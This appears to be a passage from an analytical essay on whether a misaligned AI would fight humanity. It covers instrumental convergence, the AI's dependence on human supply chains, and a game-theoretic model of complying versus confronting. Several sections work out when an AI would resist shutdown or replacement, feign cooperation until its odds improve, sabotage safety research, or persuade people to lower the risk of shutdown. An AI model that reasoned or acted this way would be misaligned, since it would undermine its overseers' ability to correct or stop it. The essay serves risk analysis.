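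By this point the argument had moved from whether an AI could acquire the motive to whether developers would notice and remove it in time. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher in the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later criticized the exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is, given the environment and what we believe about the AI's goal, that seeking power is the best policy or that an AI would learn to seek it.

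### How strong is the tendency?

Gallow tried to answer roughly that question and found a weak tendency. He first separates the claim that power or resources would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. People often confuse the two. Being a billionaire would help most people, but few try to become one because it takes a lot of work and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to start by hoarding resources, since that would delay the milk.

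Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about what the AI wants. The objection is only partly convincing, because a more capable AI would be less likely to fail whatever its goals were, although it might still not want to spend the time.

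He then imagines a superintelligence whose desires we sample at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the options are exterminating humanity and dancing the Macarena. He finds three biases when there are more options or a series of choices.

The first is toward options that leave less to chance. He measures this by squaring the probabilities of an option's possible outcomes, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. An option with one certain outcome scores 1, one with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71, and one with four scores 0.5. An uncertain option's value averages over good and bad outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a certain option is more likely to be the best or the worst. The effect can be small. In an example with three options, the AI's chances of choosing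 them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

The second bias is toward keeping its present desires. The third is toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose the AI can take one prize today or wait and choose one of four others later. If it is equally likely to want any of the five most, today's prize is best one time in five, by the same kind of count that made shutdown best one time in four.

None of the three leads directly to an attack on people. Gallow points out that a plan to exterminate humanity might depend heavily on how people respond, in which case it would leave more to chance than the alternatives. A world without people might also offer the AI fewer choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions. A bias toward further choices is also not the same as a bias toward survival. He describes an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round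 of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its desires are random, it will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

Treating this as an estimate for real AI has two problems. First, results about one-off choices leave out the main reason to gather resources, which is to use them later, and when Gallow allows for later choices he does find a bias. Second, nobody would pick an AI's goals at random. Developers want systems that make money, do research or win contracts, and extra resources are nearly always useful for such goals, so the tendency could be stronger than Gallow finds. Training could also produce an AI that cares only about finishing the task in front of it, which would weaken the tendency. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it want to do that task, and he ends by calling for empirical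 work on what AI systems will want.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends the criticism to the leading defenses of instrumental convergence in general. He argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of these defenses establishes one strong enough. The theorem-proving AI described earlier shows how large the gap is. If it stays on for one more night, it gains power in Turner's sense because it can achieve more of its possible goals, but its operators would lose very little and might not even notice.

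*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds a similar gap in Bostrom's version. Bostrom's argument assumes that certain means would promote a wide range of goals, so it needs an account of what counts as promoting a goal. The paper considers two kinds of account, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. On a probability account, taking over a power station would promote an AI's goal even if it only raised the chance of success from 99% to 99.1%, but the AI might have a better option.

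A defender could reply to Thorstad that the thesis does not need to hold for nearly every AI to be worrying. Suppose people build 50 superintelligent systems, and each independently has a 2% chance of having a goal that makes a takeover attempt worthwhile. The chance that at least one has such a goal is about 64%. These numbers are invented, and independence is doubtful for systems that share training methods or are copies of one another. But the reply is reasonable against anyone who treats a weak tendency as negligible. It provides less support for the claim that we should expect war by default.

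### Would an AI protect its present goals?

An AI might also resist people to stop them from changing its goals. If an AI that wants paperclips lets its developers retrain it to want staples, there will be fewer paperclips. This motive could apply even when the AI's survival isn't threatened, since developers who don't want to switch an AI off might still want to correct it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. If the paperclip AI gives up its goal tonight, it won't have that goal tomorrow, so it won't be failing to take the means to it. On their view, the AI would be irrational if it wanted paperclips and refused to make them, but not if it stopped wanting them.

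A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that this is a dispute over words. The commenter argued that the AIs to worry about are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him willing to kill, even though he would no longer mind killing once he took it.

The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about the kind of agent this literature usually discusses. An agent that picks actions by their predicted results will compare a future in which it keeps its goal with one in which it does not. If it expects 10,000 more theorems to be proved in the first and 100 in the second, it will choose the first. Southan and his co-authors could accept this and still say that rationality does not force an AI to be such an agent. Their argument would then make it less certain that a superintelligence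 would resist retraining, but give little reason to think that one that already cares about results would not. Gallow, who is sceptical of most of Bostrom's list, thinks that keeping one's present desires is the most plausible item on it.

An agent can also have good reason to change its goals. Self-Aware Systems suggests that an AI facing imprisonment for a crime might agree to add respect for the law to its goals if it had to do so to stay free. A paperclip AI that accepted this deal would make fewer paperclips than if it were free with its old goals, but more than if it were in prison. So even an AI that wants to keep its goals won't necessarily fight everyone who proposes to change them.

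### From a motive to a war

Instrumental convergence offers people who expect a war with AI a motive that does not depend on malice. An AI with a far-reaching goal may have reason to stop people from switching it off and to want resources they hold. To argue that this would lead to combat, they must also show that force would serve the AI better than any quieter method and that people could hit back for long enough to make it a fight, since the motive implies neither.

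The two motives are also likely to be strongest at different times. An AI that runs in a few data centers under human control can lose everything within an hour, so its self-preservation motive is strongest when it is least able to fight. If it later becomes far more powerful, people will be less of a threat, though they might still build a rival AI. The resource motive would then matter more, but people might no longer be able to resist. A long war requires a period in between, when people are still a serious threat and the AI is strong enough to fight them. Goldstein's AIs of roughly human-level power would fit that period, but instrumental convergence gives no reason to think the period would last.

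The same motives also give the AI a reason to avoid war at any stage, because war would endanger its survival and consume resources it could use for its goal.

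## What a networked AI would lose by fighting

How much an AI would lose in a war depends on what it needs to keep running. Every copy of a networked AI runs on chips in a building, and the chips need constant electricity and cooling. Copies in different buildings need cables to stay in contact. All this equipment wears out, and people make and install the replacements. An AI at war with people in general would be fighting the power station staff, repair crews and chip engineers it depends on.

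### Why killing everyone might be suicide

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that this describes how humans could lose but doesn't show that the AI would win, since both sides can lose a conflict.

1. AI systems run on electricity from a grid. People operate the power plants and make the countless parts that the plants need.
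2. The processors that do most of the computing for AI last about five to seven years, by AI Impacts' estimate.
3. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each step depends on a few companies, the steps take place in different parts of the world, and engineers learn much of the work from one another because nobody has written it down.
4. An AI that killed everyone, starting from something like today's economy, would therefore lose its power and its supply of chips.
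5. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, so it has a strong reason not to do this.

Suppose the theorem-proving AI has 60,000 processors of evenly spread ages that each last six years. Without replacements, it would lose 10,000 a year and have half of them left after three years. This assumes that the power stays on, but power plants without staff or spare parts would probably stop long before the processors wore out.

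The conclusion depends heavily on premise 5. AI Impacts grants that an AI without long-term goals might not care about dooming itself, but says it would also have less reason to kill everyone to gather resources. That reply does not cover an AI that faces certain shutdown. Such an AI has very little to lose, because a few weeks on an unattended grid are better than none. So the argument is strongest for an AI that expects to keep running if it does nothing.

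### Could the AI replace the workers?

The AI could try to avoid this loss by learning the workers' skills. AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of having learned them all until it had tried them, and that killing everyone beforehand would make its future depend on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

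The number of skills makes this a serious problem. If keeping the system going took 1,000 different jobs, and the AI had a 99.9% chance of managing each one without practice, it would manage all of them only about 37% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and they allow the AI one attempt at each job. With enough spare parts in store, it could fail and try again.)

Chip-making may be the hardest case. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how an AI could acquire the unwritten knowledge it requires. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings a particular machine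 needs. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, expects AI to learn much of this beforehand, since companies could profit by training it to do the work. She thinks it could figure out the rest from textbooks and experiments.

An AI could also practice before it attacked. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because it is much easier to tell whether a superintelligence is running a chip factory or its own power grid than whether it is lying about its goals. That argument assumes the AI would have to practice in secret. If companies hand over their plants to save money, the AI can learn each job openly, with its owners' encouragement, and no single company might notice when machines take over the last job.

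AI Impacts also considers whether the AI could enslave or persuade the workers until it had their skills. It would need the cooperation of everyone with a relevant skill, in many countries and probably with many political views, which is much harder than winning over a small group it chose. But most of these people would not need persuading. A copper miner already helps keep data centers running in exchange for wages, and might go on doing so without knowing or caring who was in charge. The AI's need for a working economy makes quiet control more attractive to it, but does not make war more attractive.

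A reader's comment under the post makes the broader criticism that AI Impacts overstates the obstacles because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. The commenter agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but asks how many. The comment suggests starting by asking whether a person with the kind of influence we might soon give to AIs, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, could make it easier for an AI to run without humans.

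The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. One reply lists some partial remedies. An AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or it might have enough automated industry to last for years while it learned to repair and expand that industry. It might also keep some people around to do the work, possibly for generations, which the commenter expects would be the fastest route to independence and take the fewest resources.

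The criticism is fair. An AI would need only enough support to last until it could build more, but AI Impacts writes as if the AI had to reproduce the whole present supply chain. Still, these remedies would take time to prepare, and the commenter who lists them agrees that current systems would be unlikely to survive killing everyone. Another commenter objects that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent. This may be true, but it supports most of what AI Impacts wanted to show, that an AI with any foresight would secure its own support before it attacked.

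Not every AI would have that foresight. One commenter imagines a mediocre AI that plays the part of a villain, seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, and does terrible damage. When it later needs maintenance, it can't reach anyone to do the work. The commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Such an AI would fail because it depended on people, but that dependence would not have deterred it from attacking them.

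### Many copies, one supply chain

Running on a network protects an AI against some losses but not others. An AI with copies on other machines can survive losing any one machine. Suppose the theorem-prover runs at ten sites, and people would have a 10% chance of destroying each one in a war, independently of the others. The chance of it losing all ten would be one in ten billion. An AI might also move to new machines during the war. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of a computer virus that spreads using AI models, which it runs on the computers it has infected.

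The ten sites still depend on the same outside supplies. Sites in one region usually share a power grid, and even sites on different continents, which don't, get their chips from the same few companies. If a war has a 5% chance of ending the supply of new chips for good, the AI has about a 5% chance of eventually losing everything, and another hundred sites would not change that. The virus has the same limitation because it can spread only to computers that somebody has built, powered and maintained.

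A raid on a data center would therefore threaten a networked AI less than a general collapse of industry and trade would, and a long war is one of the more likely causes of such a collapse.

### Damage to both sides

The two sides would also be fighting over equipment that both use. If the AI cut the power to a country, people would lose their water pumps, hospitals and refrigerated food, and the AI would lose every data center there once the backup fuel ran out. If people cut the power to stop the AI, they would suffer much the same losses. A strike on a data center inside a city would also hit people living nearby.

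A permanent blackout might kill a great many people but would probably leave survivors, since people lived without electricity for most of history, whereas no copy of the AI could run without power. The AI could shut down most of its copies and get by on a small supply, though, while people can't stop eating. An AI that wanted everyone dead would have to keep its equipment working for longer than one that only wanted to win, because, as Vermeer wrote in Scientific American, it would have to take further action even after society had begun to collapse.

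People are also coming to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers an organization that has the legal right and physical access to disable a system, but no workable alternative to it. If that system handles payments, deliveries or medical care, the organization may find it very hard to switch off. Independent backups, staff who remember how to do the work and tested changeover procedures would all make switching it off less disruptive.

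This makes war less likely in one respect, because people who cannot switch an AI off without serious harm to themselves are less of a threat to its survival. But it is not reassuring, because they could lose effective control without any confrontation.

### Robots, chip plants and power in 2026

How long an AI would need people depends mostly on machines that can do physical work. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants and robots, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities to do this. In her debate with Lee, she guessed that it took tens of millions of people to sustain the AI systems then running, but said she did not know the real number and would like somebody to work it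 out.

Cotra says manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires just the right force, which the human hand judges using its many touch sensors. He is equally worried about reliability. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

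Some of these robots are already cheap. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the price of the child-sized Unitree G1 as about $13,500. It calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. This assumes that the robot needs no help. If every hour of its work took half an hour of a technician's time at the same wage, the payback time would double to 12 weeks. That is still an excellent investment, but the AI would need the technician. Lee expects that in much of the economy, machines will do 95% to 99% of a job and people will do the rest.

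Chip plants may already be close to this. Lee supposes that machines do most of the routine work and that people are there largely to fix the machines, though he says he does not know the industry well. Cotra expects strong pressure to automate further, because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. People still run the power plants, but neither Lee nor Cotra has figures for how automated the power supply or TSMC is, and Cotra suggests this as a research project.

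Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. The economics writer Noah Smith, in a 2026 column in Asia Times, admits that he failed to foresee how well AI would write code but still thinks the rise of the robots is "a ways away."

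A lot depends on how fast robots could multiply. According to *The industrial explosion*, the world's robot population most recently took six years to double, but factories run entirely by robots under AI direction could copy themselves about once a year. Growing from 10,000 useful humanoids to about 10 million takes ten doublings, which would take ten years at the faster rate and 60 at the slower one. The faster rate assumes that AI has already automated all mental work and that robots have replaced the people in the factories. Someone who shares Lee's doubts about hands and repairs would say that replacing those people is the difficult part.

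OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagines a similar process in an essay quoted in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?*. People build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and the robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip plants. A million robots that never stopped would work about as many hours as four million people on a 40-hour week, well short of the tens of millions in Cotra's guess. To close the gap, the robots would also have to be more productive per hour than people, or other machines would have to do much of the work.

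### When the dependence would end

Machines would have to take over every essential step before an AI could do without people. They would have to mine the raw materials, including the very pure quartz used for silicon wafers, then make the wafers, the chips and the equipment that chip plants use. They would also have to build and run the power stations and data centers, and repair all of this, including the repair robots. Some of the work is in awkward places, such as the tops of telephone poles and the crawl spaces where people connect fiber-optic cables. Automating only the most profitable steps would not be enough, since a single step that needed people could hold up the others. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining work. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, although nobody knows how to build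 these.

The dependence would probably end gradually. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that any industry could cross. At *adequacy*, machines can produce at least a little without people. At *parity*, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. The invented numbers below illustrate these thresholds for chip and power production, with the combined output of people and machines set at 100 in each row.

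| Stage | Machines alone | People alone | Effect on the AI's supplies if everyone died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 50 | It loses all of them |
| Adequacy | 2 | 40 | It loses 98% |
| Parity | 30 | 29 | It loses 70% |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 | It gains 5% |

At adequacy, an AI could survive killing everyone but would lose nearly all its supplies. At parity, it would still lose most of them, even without counting equipment destroyed in the fighting. An AI could therefore have enough machines to survive without people and still have much use for them. People might even become more valuable to an AI for a time. *The industrial explosion* predicts that human workers under AI direction will raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace them.

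However, the AI Impacts argument has a serious gap, because an AI that needs some people does not need all of them. Cotra asks about a stage when unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks the number might eventually fall to thousands. An AI could then rely on a small group of coerced or willing people and fight everyone else without destroying the labor it depends on.

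Until something like this becomes possible, an AI that expects to be left running has good reason to delay any attack. The delay would not make the AI safe, because it could use the time to encourage the automation that would remove its reason to wait.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that humanity would lose its trade leverage over machines that could sustain and expand an economy by themselves. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that for almost any preference an AI might have, people would not be the best way to satisfy it. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would go to any trouble to keep us, but our being useless to it would not by itself give it a motive to attack us. People could still come to great harm without being attacked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes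 an economy so devoted to AI that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people need to live.

An AI that no longer needed human workers might still be vulnerable to human attackers. Robots can run a power station without being able to protect it from a missile. If people could destroy much of what the AI relied on, it would still have a lot to lose in a war.

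## When confrontation would pay, and the alternatives

An AI with a lot to lose in a war might still try to take control if it expected to lose more by doing nothing. Under human control it can keep working, but somebody may switch it off at any time. If it takes control, it suffers whatever losses the attempt causes and then works without that risk. Saklakov turned this comparison into a formula in a January 2026 preprint.

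### Saklakov's model

In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 for each time step in which it runs. While people control it, they have a probability p of shutting it down in each step, after which it earns nothing. The AI discounts future rewards by a factor of g per step. If g is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 when it is one step away and about 0.37 when it is 100 steps away.

If the AI complies, a reward that lies t steps ahead counts as g^t, and the chance that the AI is still running by then is (1 − p)^t. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future steps gives the value of complying:

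1 / (1 − g(1 − p))

If the AI confronts people, it pays a one-off cost C and earns nothing in that step. From then on it earns 1 in every step, and nobody can shut it down. Confronting is therefore worth:

g / (1 − g) − C

For g = 0.99 and p = 0.01, complying is worth 50.25, and confronting would be worth 99 if it had no cost. The AI therefore does better by confronting as long as the cost is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov also considers a less patient AI in more danger, with g = 0.9 and p = 0.1, for which the limit is 3.74. The table gives the limit in these two cases and in four others calculated from the same formulas.

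| Chance of shutdown per step | Patient AI (g = 0.99) | Less patient AI (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.01 | Not worth it even if free |
| 1% | 48.75 | Not worth it even if free |
| 10% | 89.83 | 3.74 |

Even if confrontation has no other downside, it uses up a step in which the AI could have earned its reward. At a 1% risk of shutdown, only an AI with a discount factor above about 0.91 values later steps enough to give up that reward. Saklakov's formula limits how much an AI would give up to avoid shutdown, and the limit is low for many AIs, although he writes that a misaligned AI would want to avoid shutdown "at virtually any cost."

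Saklakov does not fix the length of a step, so it is hard to say in ordinary terms how patient these AIs are. If a step is a year, an AI with g = 0.99 cares a lot about the next century, but if a step is a day, it values a reward a year from now at less than 3% of the same reward today.

### Would people strike first?

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. He claims that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists once confronting costs the AI nothing on balance. (An equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither side would gain by changing only its own.) The argument runs as follows:

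1. If people trust the AI, it does at least as well by fighting as by cooperating.
2. The worst outcome for people is to trust an AI that attacks them, so if they expect an attack they should shut it down first.
3. The AI knows this, so it gains nothing by cooperating.
4. At least one side therefore attacks.

If the AI would be worse off fighting, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, because the AI has no reason to attack people and people have no need to give up a useful system.

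The argument holds if the AI would gain by fighting, but not if it would exactly break even. In that case the AI has no reason to switch from cooperating to fighting, so trust and cooperation would still be an equilibrium by the usual definition, though a fragile one. A bigger problem is that the argument requires both sides to know each other's incentives. Saklakov himself argues that checking whether a complex AI would gain by fighting may take more computation than anyone could manage. People would then have to act on suspicion, and he accepts that they might attack an AI that never wanted to fight.

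*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same situation as a possible security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain an advantage over them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Saklakov keeps the chance of shutdown fixed, but his formula can show how such fears would reinforce each other. Suppose that the patient AI would have to give up 20 units to take control. When the risk of shutdown is 0.1% per step, it would give up only 8, so it complies. If people grow nervous and their precautions raise the risk to 1%, it would give up as much as 48.75, so it confronts them.

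### If the attempt could fail

Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted and misaligned AI will confront people by default, assuming that confrontation always succeeds and that waiting neither lowers its cost nor makes it more likely to work. He states both assumptions but doesn't work out what happens without them. The figures in the rest of this comparison come from adding a chance of failure to his formulas, so they are not his. They are for an AI with g = 0.99 and a cost of 1. If the attempt fails, the AI gets nothing and still bears the cost.

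At a 1% risk of shutdown per step, complying is worth 50.25 and a successful confrontation is worth 99, so the AI needs at least a 52% chance of success for confrontation to be the better choice. At a 0.1% risk, complying is worth 91, and it needs a 93% chance. With no risk of shutdown, complying is worth 100, more than a certain victory.

An AI that faces little risk of shutdown would thus have to be almost sure of winning before it confronted people. This also changes the conclusion about peace. An AI with a 60% chance of success would be worse off on average if it confronted people, as long as the risk of shutdown stayed below about 0.7% per step, so peace could be stable by Saklakov's own criterion.

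The less willing the operators of such an AI are to switch it off, the less reason it has to fight them. But the off-switch is their main protection if the AI misbehaves, and they may not know the AI's chance of winning a fight well enough to say how low the risk of shutdown must be to keep it peaceful.

The model also understates the AI's incentive for confrontation, because it assumes that taking control brings only safety. The AI earns 1 per step both before and after it takes control. If control also gave it enough extra computers to double its reward, it would need only a 26% chance of success to justify confrontation at a 1% risk of shutdown, and 46% at a 0.1% risk. Even with no risk of shutdown, it would be willing to confront people at odds slightly better than even.

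### Waiting for better odds

An AI that can win 60% of the time today might do better to wait. If its risk of shutdown is 1% per step, confronting people now is worth 58.4 in expected reward. Suppose its chance of winning would rise to 90% after 20 steps. It has an 18% chance of being shut down before then, and it values a later victory less. Even so, the reward it expects while waiting is worth 16.6 now and the attempt at the end adds 58.9, so waiting is worth about 75.6.

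A much smaller improvement, from 60% to just over 64%, would make up for the delay and the danger, because the AI keeps earning its reward while it waits. Any AI that expects to grow stronger at a reasonable pace has a reason to behave well for now, even if its present odds are good, so good behavior from a capable AI is weak evidence about its intentions.

If people had a 2.5% chance of shutting the AI down in each step, acting now and waiting would be worth about the same to it. At any higher chance, the AI would do better to act now.

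The odds might also get worse. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the first superintelligence will arrive in a world already changed by somewhat weaker AIs. Developers will probably have used many of these to strengthen computer security and test ways of monitoring their successors. Other companies' systems would also be improving quickly. If all this reduced the AI's chance of success from 60% to 40% over the 20 steps, waiting and then confronting people would be worth only about 42, less than never confronting them, so the AI would have to act early or give up the idea.

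Saklakov suggests that if two misaligned AIs exist, one might confront people first to gain an advantage over the other. Losing to its rival could be as bad for that AI as being shut down, and might come with no more warning.

### The fear of replacement

The most predictable danger for an AI that waits to act is that its developers will replace it with a better one. Being retired on schedule ends its chance to act as surely as being shut down because its developers suspect it.

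Suppose that the patient AI knows its developers will replace it after ten steps, and that it places no value on what its successor does. Complying is now worth only 9.2, because little reward remains, and the chance of success that would justify a confrontation falls from 52% to about 10%. Even with this deadline, the AI can still do better by waiting. If its chance of success would rise evenly from 60% to 90% over 20 steps, its best plan is to cooperate until the tenth step and attack then, with a chance of 73.5%. That is worth about 68, compared with 58.4 for attacking at once. Its cooperation during the first nine steps would therefore give the company very little evidence about whether it would attack.

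An early AI might still be unable to do anything about its replacement. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, describes CoCo-Q, a fictional AI that wants to dominate the future. By March 2028, CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at a leading AI company. It looks for chances to seize control and finds several security holes in its data center, but none is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. It does its work, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. Its successor, which the company deploys that December, eventually brings one about.

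Redwood Research counts an AI as early if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is no more than about 1%. At those odds, confrontation has a slightly negative value for the AI in the model, even if its developers are about to replace it. An AI between CoCo-Q and its successor would be more dangerous, since it might have a 10% or 20% chance and only a few months to use it. The prospect of replacement is therefore most likely to cause an attack from an AI that has some chance of winning but will soon be out of date.

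The AI might also accept replacement instead of fighting if it expected its successor to serve its goals. Redwood Research describes three ways this could happen and has doubts about all of them. The two might happen to have similar goals, but this becomes less likely if the company changes its training methods between models, and it wouldn't help an AI that cares about its own survival. The successor might reward the earlier AI for its help, but the two cannot agree on this in advance. Finally, the earlier AI might secretly shape its successor's training. It would then have to give the successor the goals it intended, which its developers had failed to do with their own model, while hiding the work and getting less feedback.

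An AI that objects to being replaced can resist without using force. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classifies behaviors that evaluators should test for, including resistance to model updates. A model might copy itself to where the company stores its successor, sabotage the successor's release, or produce work that makes the successor look worse. A company might mistake these confrontations for ordinary technical trouble.

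### Persuading people to leave it running

Saklakov's AI can either comply or take control, but a real AI would have many options between the two. Carlsmith recommends comparing the AI's best "rogue" option with its best alternative. This means asking how well the AI would do without going rogue, how much it wants what power would bring, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to get that power, and how bad failure would be. An employee who considers hacking the company's payment system has to answer the same questions, and also judge how likely the plan is to work.

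If the AI is trying to avoid shutdown, the obvious alternative to force is to persuade people not to shut it down. The table compares some of its options, again for g = 0.99, a 1% risk of shutdown and a cost of 1.

| What the AI does | Value |
|---|---|
| Complies | 50.3 |
| Confronts people now, with a 60% chance | 58.4 |
| Persuades people to halve the risk of shutdown, then complies | 66.9 |
| Waits 20 steps, then confronts them with a 90% chance | 75.6 |
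| Halves the risk of shutdown, waits 20 steps, then confronts them with a 90% chance | 82.6 |
| Confronts people now, certain to win | 98.0 |
| Persuades people never to shut it down, then complies | 100.0 |

Halving the risk of shutdown is worth more than a confrontation with a 60% chance of success, and it may take no more than being useful and pleasant to work with. Persuading people never to shut it down is better than a certain victory. (The table treats persuasion as free and sure to work. An AI whose manipulation came to light could find that the risk of shutdown had gone up.)

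But an AI can also use persuasion to prepare for force. The AI that halves the risk and then waits for better odds does better than the one that halves the risk and keeps complying, and nobody could tell them apart for the first 20 steps. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, similarly expects that if developers tried to make a harmless plan the AI's best option, they would instead get plans that look harmless while shifting conditions in the AI's favor.

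Persuasion could also gain an AI much more than its own safety. Another commenter imagines AI systems inventing an ideology as infectious as communism and Christianity combined, which leads people to accept starvation so that a robot economy can keep growing. The AI systems would then have taken over without fighting, and possibly without breaking any law.

### Getting rich instead

An AI that wants resources could earn them. Matthew Barnett, who doubts that AIs would take over by force, argued in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that an AI has to choose between trying to take over the world and steal everyone's property, and working within a system of law, trade and compromise, where it could become very rich and buy as many paperclips as it likes. The choice depends on which strategy leaves the AI better off. Barnett stresses that this is a separate question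 from whether it could win, since an AI might calculate that taking over the world would result in a net loss of one paperclip.

Barnett argues that force need not become more attractive as an AI grows stronger, because the benefits of a takeover can shrink as fast as its downsides. An AI that could easily defeat everyone could probably also outcompete them, and would have less to fear from them.

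Suppose an AI lawfully owns 95% of the world's resources, and a war to take the rest would destroy a tenth of everything. Even if it were certain to win, it would end up with only 90% of the original total, so it should leave people their 5%. Now suppose it owns only 20%. The same war would raise its holdings from 20% to 90%. Barnett's argument works well for the AI that is already rich, but it doesn't by itself explain why the poorer one would not fight. The poorer AI might wait if it expected to earn most of the other 80% in peace. It would have more reason to take what it could if it expected its developers to replace it first, or governments to tax its fortune away.

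Carlsmith considers an AI that could take over the world very easily, by many different routes. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failing, and it could probably find a route that avoided anything it objected to doing. Even a small benefit would then be enough to motivate a takeover. For example, if the AI that owned 95% could get the rest without destroying anything, it would gain a further 5%. Carlsmith thinks the argument is much harder to make when takeover is not this easy. In his reply to comments on the earlier post, he says he does not know of a very clean argument that weaker AIs would seek power in dangerous ways. Instead, he sees a catalog of difficulties that becomes more worrying as takeover gets easier.

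Barnett also argues from history that a difference in values is not enough to make agents attack one another. He does not share all his values with anyone else, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. If different values were enough, we should have seen far more attempts at takeover. This is a good reason to reject the simplest version of the argument for war. It is less reassuring about an AI that could win easily, because hardly any human has been in that position, and people may take an easy gain that they would not work for. As Carlsmith observes, few people try to become billionaires, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars.

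Barnett limits his argument to violent or unlawful takeovers, and concedes that it does not cover people handing control to AIs peacefully and legally. One of his critics gives a borderline case in which AI systems bribe politicians to legalize the heat from their factories, and the factories then multiply across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. Barnett considers this violent and unlawful. The critic replies that the AIs could lobby legally instead, and that people do not usually call pollution violent, even when it causes floods. Either way, an AI that preferred getting rich to going to war could still be lethal, so the absence of war would not show that people were safe.

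### Avoidance and cooperation

Another argument for peace comes from evolutionary biology and game theory. Animals whose interests conflict seldom try to wipe each other out. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch more rodents there. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and most people never think about plankton. On this view, cooperation, avoidance and indifference are the usual results when agents with different goals share a world. Greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or find ways of working with them, so it gives no reason to expect destruction to become more common.

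The last step is the weak one, because greater ability might reduce all these losses, but not necessarily equally. Avoidance also has a disadvantage for a patient agent, because the losses continue for as long as it avoids people. If staying out of people's way loses an AI 0.1 units of utility per step, then at g = 0.99 its total discounted loss is 10. It should prefer to remove the problem permanently if doing so would lose it less than that. An AI that cared less about the future would be more inclined to tolerate the nuisance.

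The animal examples also leave out that people could switch an AI off or build another AI to compete with it. Jellyfish and plankton can't do the equivalent to humans. And indifference can do harm, since people have destroyed many rainforest species without ever thinking about them. The examples do show that a conflict of interest often ends without a fight, and they suggest considering what an AI would lose by avoiding people before assuming that it would attack.

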